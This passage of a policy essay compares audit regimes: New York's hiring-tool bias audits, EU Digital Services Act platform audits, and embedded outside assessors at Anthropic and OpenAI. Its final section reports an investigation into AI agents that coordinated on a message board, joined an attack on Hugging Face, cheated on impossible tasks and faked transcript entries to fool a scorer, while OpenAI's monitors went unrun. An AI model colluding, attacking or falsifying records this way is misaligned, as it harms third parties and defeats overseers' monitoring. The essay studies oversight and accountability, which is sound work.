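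An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether the law covers it and doesn't have to disclose its decision. The paper calls this "null compliance". The 14 reports would mean a compliance rate of 70 percent if 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs were using covered tools, but 7 percent if 200 were.

The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

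Employers have a good reason not to publish a bad audit, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at about $547,500 a year for a tool. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students began. The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results.

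### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the audits' quality. The researchers searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published by November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

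At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This is roughly compatible with the Cornell sample, where nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had the same chance of being low as in the Cornell sample, and low ratios were scattered at random, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one.

Many of the audits had basic faults. In 54 percent of them, at least one group had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the rate of the group that did best. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the best one. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86 percent of the audits.

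The rules normally require data from real applicants, but they allow "test data" when there isn't enough. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for imaginary applicants. An audit like this will tend to find the software fair whatever the software does. Employers that use the same product can also pool their data and share one audit. This keeps costs down, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

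Missing information about applicants is harder to fix. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, then the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

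The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the software rejected every one. The upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to the group and the software selected every one. Suppose the software selects 180 of 500 Black applicants and 200 of 500 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9, and the race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If the selection rate for white applicants stays at 40 percent, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.43.

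On this basis, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. But the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent. Employers could narrow the range with almost no extra work by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the software selected, which they should already know.

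Some auditors drew confident conclusions anyway. One gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the software's maker, but a company chooses its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one.

### How the city enforced the law

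In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firm summary *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) gives the same main figures.

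The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several. The violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had a workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but they did not use the workbook or ask for help.

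The department had found the 32 companies in lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had already published an audit. Checking them could not reveal a company that used a tool in secret.

The department relied on complaints to find the others, and it received extremely few. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline by calling it with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline might not have helped much, because applicants generally learn about a tool from the employer's notice. The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report employers that use a tool without an audit, but an employer that ignores the law completely gives no notice, so it is the least likely to attract a complaint.

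The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, because its methods would have turned up little evidence either way. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check whether companies renew their audits each year, get technical help, and ask companies to demonstrate their software. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process to find violators without relying on complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

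WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In the autumn of 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, but it is not yet clear how much of the new effort will go into it. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, while the comptroller's auditors called such actions rare.

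### Which faults the city could cure

The law does worst on certainty, because an employer and an official could easily disagree about whether a score outweighed an interview. If recruiters opened only the hundred highest-scoring applications out of a thousand, an official could confirm that from the software's logs. But if recruiters read every application with the score displayed beside it, no record would show how much the score influenced them, so some of the uncertainty is inherent in the law's test.

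The city can avoid this fault by dropping the test. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns information about applicants into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. An inspector could check whether a system does this by watching it work. The law would then also cover tools that recruiters barely look at, and employers would lose a reason to rely on them less. The change still seems worthwhile, because it would give officials a rule they can apply.

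Even with a clearer definition, the city would still need to find out who uses the software. It could require every large employer to post one of three statements: that it uses a covered tool, with a link to the audit; that it uses hiring software but considers it outside the law, with the reason; or that it uses none. Anyone could then see when an employer had broken the rule by posting nothing. The students found several employers that already published something similar, so the burden should be small. An invoice from a software vendor would expose a false claim to use no tool, though it would not show how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

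More staff would help most with the audits that employers have already published. A clerk with no technical training could spot an impact ratio above 1 or a missing date. But extra reviewers would not find tools that employers haven't disclosed unless the department also began its own investigations. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to begin them, while the comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allowed it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses them mainly in relation to consumer law. If the comptroller is right, the department was partly responsible for the lack of investigations, and New York could afford the few investigators needed to start.

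The law does poorly on economy because it produces too little information for the work it causes. Employers pay for audits that omit important facts, and the audits are scattered across the employers' websites. Six researchers needed hundreds of hours to find them and extract the figures. A public register would fix much of this. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file an audit with the department, in a standard machine-readable format, before using a tool. The department could then see at once whose audit had expired. It already works this way with employment agencies. In February, DCWP (2026) announced that it was sending compliance notices to more than 270 registered agencies in a single week.

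### Effects that the counts miss

The law may have changed hiring more than the small number of audits suggests. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Others may have kept the software but told recruiters to give it less weight. Both responses are legal and neither produces an audit report, so a student who found no report on a company's website couldn't tell whether the company was breaking the law.

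Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is getting employers to examine their hiring software. To decide whether the law applies, an employer must at least find out what the software does and discuss whether the company needs it. Vendors might also correct a biased tool after a private audit, which would help applicants even if nobody published the result.

But an employer that drops its software does not necessarily become fairer. Human recruiters also discriminate, and the law does not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio for them. An employer might also reduce the software's weight in its written policy while its recruiters keep using it as before.

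Software vendors could help answer these questions, because they know which customers use their tools and which cities the jobs are in. If use fell in New York after July 2023 but not in Chicago or Boston, the law would be a likely cause. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and the city could use that study to ask vendors for their usage records.

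## European audits of large online platforms

New York's law depends on employers admitting that they use hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, avoids this problem because the European Commission publishes a list of the platforms that must be audited every year. The law also guarantees auditors access to each platform's data and staff. But auditors have mostly checked whether platforms had procedures for managing risk, and much less often whether those procedures worked.

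### Coverage, access and payment

The audits cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) mentions services as different as TikTok, LinkedIn, Booking.com and Pornhub. The Commission designates each service by name, which makes a missing report easy to notice, whereas the students in New York could not list the missing audits there. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists two services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, that had published no audit by December 2025.

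The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining its decisions to users and managing risks to society. Under the rules described in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the platform must give the auditor access to its own and relevant subcontractors' documents, computer systems, test environments and premises. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty.

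The platform chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bars an audit firm from taking a fee that depends on the result or from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months.

For each duty, the auditor gives one of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
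| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmark |
| Negative | It did not comply |
| No conclusion | The auditor did not have enough evidence to decide |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If no conclusion is negative, a single "positive with comments" makes the overall opinion qualified. The platform then has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it can reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

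### Results of the first rounds

Platforms published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, while FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services, all but Wikipedia, received a qualified or negative opinion.

The negative overall opinions mostly reflect the rule that a single failure makes the whole opinion negative, rather than lawbreaking on a huge scale. Of the auditors' conclusions on individual duties, 72 percent were positive and only 11 percent were negative. A typical service had about 70 duties. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each one independently, its chance of a negative opinion would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51 percent. With a 6 percent chance of failing each, it would be about 99 percent. The overall opinion therefore reveals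 little about whether a platform has one small fault or dozens of serious ones.

The second round, in late 2025, included four more services. These are KPMG's figures, with the overall opinions for 2024 worked out from its percentages:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Qualified overall | 2 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 1 | 1 |
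| No overall opinion | 0 | 2 |
| Share of conclusions that were negative | 11% | 6% |

Wikipedia went from a perfect record to the largest share of negative conclusions. This may be partly because its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG counted each judgment once for every duty in the article.

Sources differ even on the first-round totals. KPMG counted 16 negative opinions, while Zornetta's table shows a finding of non-compliance at only eight services. The text of Zornetta's article describes another at the fashion retailer Zalando. Zornetta and KPMG probably differ on how to classify a platform that complied with some exceptions.

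### Checking a procedure

The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and threats to elections, public health and children. Regulators, platforms and auditors have no agreed way to measure these risks or decide how much reduction is enough. The Commission's audit rules leave the benchmarks to platforms and auditors. Large audit firms objected when the Commission consulted them, warning that this would make platforms hard to compare and might compromise the auditors' independence. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, said platforms could supply the criteria that auditors use to assess them.

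According to Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY's audit of YouTube inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning that YouTube had used to score the probability and severity of each risk. EY's report does not make clear whether EY questioned those scores or formed its own view of the risks. EY also compared the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to show people, with what YouTube had told the public. But it gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

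An auditor who checks only that a platform followed its procedure can miss a wrong risk score. Suppose a platform scores the probability and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and acts on any result of 10 or more. It gives the risk that its recommendations will show teenagers videos promoting eating disorders a 2 for probability and a 4 for severity, and does nothing because the result is 8. The auditor would confirm that staff had filled in the scores, given reasons and applied the threshold. To check the result itself, an auditor would open test accounts as 14-year-olds and count the videos. If they appeared in most sessions, the probability should have been at least 4, which would have raised the result to at least 16 and required the platform to act.

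In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly confined themselves to procedures. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have been assessed.

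The auditors were just as cautious about interpreting the law. EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Facebook had defined "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. It had defined posting illegal content "frequently" as doing so seven times in a year, after which it would block the user in the affected country for 24 hours.

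The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Meta audits applied this test using the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult, so an auditor using this definition would find nothing wrong with showing them such advertising.

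Different definitions also make the results hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms handled the duty to let influencers label their advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently but passed all eight platforms.

### Checking a result

Auditors did better when they could compare a platform's claim with a record. Platforms must publish figures on how they moderate content, and Deloitte could check those from Zalando, an online clothes shop, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the shop was. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data, got different numbers from the published ones, and concluded that Zalando had given the public incorrect information.

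An audit only works if the records exist. Deloitte could not verify LinkedIn's figures because LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems that produced them. The finding was still useful, since LinkedIn could easily start keeping an inventory.

Auditors can also test compliance with some duties concerning algorithms. Platforms must let users change how the recommender system chooses content. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, notes that EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. EY seems to have relied mostly on documents for Facebook. KPMG admitted that it could not confirm that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

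Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got worse conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed on the basis of claims with little published evidence. They studied only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. But if admitting doubt leads to a worse result, auditors have a reason not to disclose it. The researchers propose that auditors test platforms with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that behave like teenagers and check whether the advertisements begin to match what each account has watched.

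KPMG's figures for the second round show how differently auditors treated different duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

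Platforms may be worse at answering people than at managing systemic risk. But auditors can also defend a finding that a platform replied late more easily than a finding that it managed systemic risk badly, because the dates on the messages prove the delay.

### When the platform can replace its auditor

The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms, advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. For this reason, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk. Holznagel argues that nothing in the DSA allows this. The practice also means that the public learns least from the audits about the platforms' most suspect conduct.

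FTI ignored the advice when it audited X. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risk, and gave negative conclusions. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X had nine findings of non-compliance in the first round and none in the second, but the overall audit opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

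This does not prove that X changed auditors to get an easier audit. FTI was not consistently tough either. It found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission did not change its view, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for failing to provide this access and for other breaches of the transparency rules.

Still, the case shows a gap in the independence rules, which protect an auditor's fee for this year's work but let the platform hire someone else next year. The shortage of firms with the required expertise makes this worse. EY did ten of the first 19 audits, seven of them for Google or Meta, so it could lose several contracts by upsetting one client. Lawmakers could fix this by having the Commission assign auditors for fixed terms and pay them from a fund that all the platforms pay into. The Commission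 could also state plainly that an investigation does not excuse skipping a duty.

### What the audits have achieved

The best argument for the audits is that they made platforms write things down. Compact, in an article by KPMG staff, who have an interest in selling audits, reports that platforms hired compliance officers and began to consider risk while designing products. The audits also revealed internal benchmarks, such as Facebook's 72 hours, that regulators and critics can now challenge.

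The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent is weaker evidence of progress. The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the negative share falls when an auditor withholds a judgment that would have been negative. But auditors did not become lenient about everything. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15 to 43 percent for the duty to tell people what happened to content they had reported.

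There is little sign that the audits have led to penalties. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits cannot have prompted it. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, but leaves open whether FTI's report has helped the Commission's continuing investigation of X's systemic risks. KPMG reached no conclusion on 19 of AliExpress's duties because of an investigation. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

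The Commission has probably made more use of the platforms' own risk assessments. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* says some of the Commission's investigations concern risks that companies had highlighted in their annual reports. An auditor who makes those reports more complete would help the Commission indirectly.

Reliable figures on the cost of the audits are hard to find. The audits cost the Commission little because it does not pay for them. Compact says that platforms have postponed some new products and features that fall under EU digital laws, but it does not say how much of the delay comes from the audits.

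The Commission has begun to supply some of the missing benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that, under these guidelines, asking users their age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies measured themselves against them in the third round of audits, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. In that round, FTI failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site because, it argued, this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument. An age check is only a proxy for children's safety, but an auditor can easily see whether a site has one.

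### Auditing the risk management of AI developers

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so these rules now apply directly to an AI developer. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users, will need risk assessments and independent audits. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. These audits will cover a service the public uses, so they probably would not have examined the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

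A law on AI developers could copy much of the system, including the public list of companies, the right of access and the one-month deadline for a reply. With that access, an auditor could check whether a developer had run the safety tests it promised and whether the published results matched its logs. An auditor could have learned from OpenAI's records that it was not running its monitors on the July tests.

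An auditor would find it much harder to check whether an AI developer had reduced the risk of a catastrophe far enough. Platforms make millions of moderation decisions, so an auditor can estimate the error rate from a sample, but there is no such sample of AI catastrophes. Test accounts work for auditing a recommender system because they receive roughly the same recommendations as real users, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Better drafting of the audit rules would not solve these problems, and an auditor who has to give an opinion anyway will be tempted to judge the paperwork instead.

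A law could at least require auditors to state, for each conclusion, whether they tested a result or only read about a procedure. Readers would then be less likely to mistake complete documentation for evidence that a model is safe.

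## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In 2026 two leading AI developers began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. How much these assessors can verify depends partly on what the company lets them see and partly on what it has claimed.

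### Four kinds of safety claim

| Claim | Example | Access the assessor needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed a procedure | "We ran our monitors on every internal test" | Logs, internal records and staff | Records made at the time that agree with each other |
| A test gave a certain score | "The model solved 80 percent of the hacking tasks" | The same version of the model, the tasks and the settings | A repeat of the test |
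| A safeguard stops a certain misuse | "Our filters block requests for help with biological weapons" | The product as users get it, and permission to attack it | Serious attempts to get past it that fail |
| A model will not act harmfully in use | "The model will not work against its developer" | Unreleased versions, training records, logs of internal use and the model's written reasoning | No one yet knows what would be enough |

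Claims about procedure are the easiest to check because computers keep records. An assessor could compare a company's list of test runs with the records from its monitors and look for runs that no monitor covered. OpenAI's July tests would have failed this check. The risk is that the assessor checks only procedure, as many auditors of online platforms did.

An assessor can check a score by running the test again, but the result will rarely be identical. If a model solved 160 of 200 tasks and the assessor tried it on 200 new ones of the same difficulty, the two scores could easily differ by five percentage points by chance, but would differ by more than eight only about once in 20 times. The assessor also needs the company's logs, to see whether it ran the test ten times and published the best result. Developers have some experience with this kind of checking. OpenAI has had outside teams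 test its models before release since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

A single successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but it is harder to show that a safeguard works. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the safeguard might still let through 0.3 percent of attacks, or 3,000 in a million. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. An assessor can therefore honestly report that a safeguard held against a skilled team for three weeks, but not that nobody can get past it.

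The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a model will behave well. To show that a model does something harmful in fewer than one task in a million, an assessor would need about three million tasks without an incident, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones people will give the model.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors start from a developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This design has a large administrative advantage, because a company that has committed itself to a specific claim can't later say that the assessor misunderstood its goals. Assessors may be able to use logs to check a claim about the past, such as "Our models have not tried to subvert us during internal use," but they can't check a prediction such as "Our models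 will not try to subvert us" that way.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. METR's staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

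OpenAI divided the assessment work among four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with "employee-like access" | Its own reports, after redactions |
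| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and perhaps its monitoring systems | Its own findings, after redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on models used only internally |
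| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms at OpenAI are tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will have six weeks of access, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce also may not publish results about internal models. This is the most serious restriction, because the main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one.

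Some of the terms are good enough for a law to copy. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any government. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its paper, describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential.

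Another of Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. An attestation is still self-report, but a company will probably take more care over a signed statement than over a conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but he argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

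All these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire automatically and can continue only with OpenAI's consent. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the AI companies look more constrained than they are, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

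Gyges also thinks METR is understaffed and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, so it is more financially independent than the firms that audit online platforms, though it still depends on the companies for access.

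### Checking a company's figure

METR has already tested one company's public claim against private data. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

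Anthropic's statement was misleading, though not false, and only someone who had seen the private report could have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

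METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the benchmark analysis lowered that part of the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

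If a law had imposed new duties on any developer whose rate of progress had doubled, METR could not have said with confidence whether it covered Anthropic, even with eleven weeks of privileged access. The remaining doubt came from the difficulty of measuring progress, and more documents might not have removed it.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable here, since a rival would want methods for speeding up AI research. METR could report its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

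Redactions mattered less in METR's (2026) earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR counted five and judged that disclosing any of them would have added little to public understanding. An assessor who has seen the redacted text can vouch for redactions in this way. But when most of the key evidence is redacted, the public has to trust the assessor almost as much as it would otherwise have had to trust the company.

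METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence offered did not establish this. A regulator would find it useful to have the evidence judged separately from the conclusion, because a company can be right by luck and then use the same reasoning about a more dangerous model.

### Six days at OpenAI

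The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what assessors can establish after something has gone wrong. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July, nine days after connecting the attack to its own tests. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune (2026), the independent report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

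OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ran 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records the investigators read came from its last week. The investigators examined only seven questions, which they had agreed on with OpenAI.

| What a regulator might ask | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol |
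| How many agents were involved? | Roughly 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack |
| Did agents try to hide what they did? | Yes, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |
| Did agents use the board to attack anyone else? | Out of scope |
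| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped it? | Out of scope, though the investigators thought its filters would probably have blocked many of the actions |
| Did OpenAI investigate properly and fix the problem? | Out of scope |

A regulator could rely on the report for what the agents did that week, but not to decide whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly, because most questions about the company's conduct were out of scope. The period covered also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation therefore could not settle when OpenAI had "discovered" the incident, which determines California's reporting deadline.

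The report also makes it harder to decide whether the agents' conduct counts as deception under California's law. The agents faked parts of their records because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them and disqualify cheats. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting the company's "controls or monitoring", although a monitor would read the same records.

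The investigators sensibly checked whether they had the right material. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They then chose 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

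This is a kind of verification, because it checks whether one set of records is complete by comparing it with another. But both sets came from OpenAI, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems. They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This model was made by OpenAI, the company under investigation, and was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. An assessor with a legal mandate could reduce this problem by also using a model from a different developer, but the assessor would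 need permission from OpenAI or a court to show that model the transcripts.

METR admits in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment when they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI seems to have been generous with its records. But any invited inspector must feel this pressure, whereas an inspector with a right of entry would not depend on future invitations.

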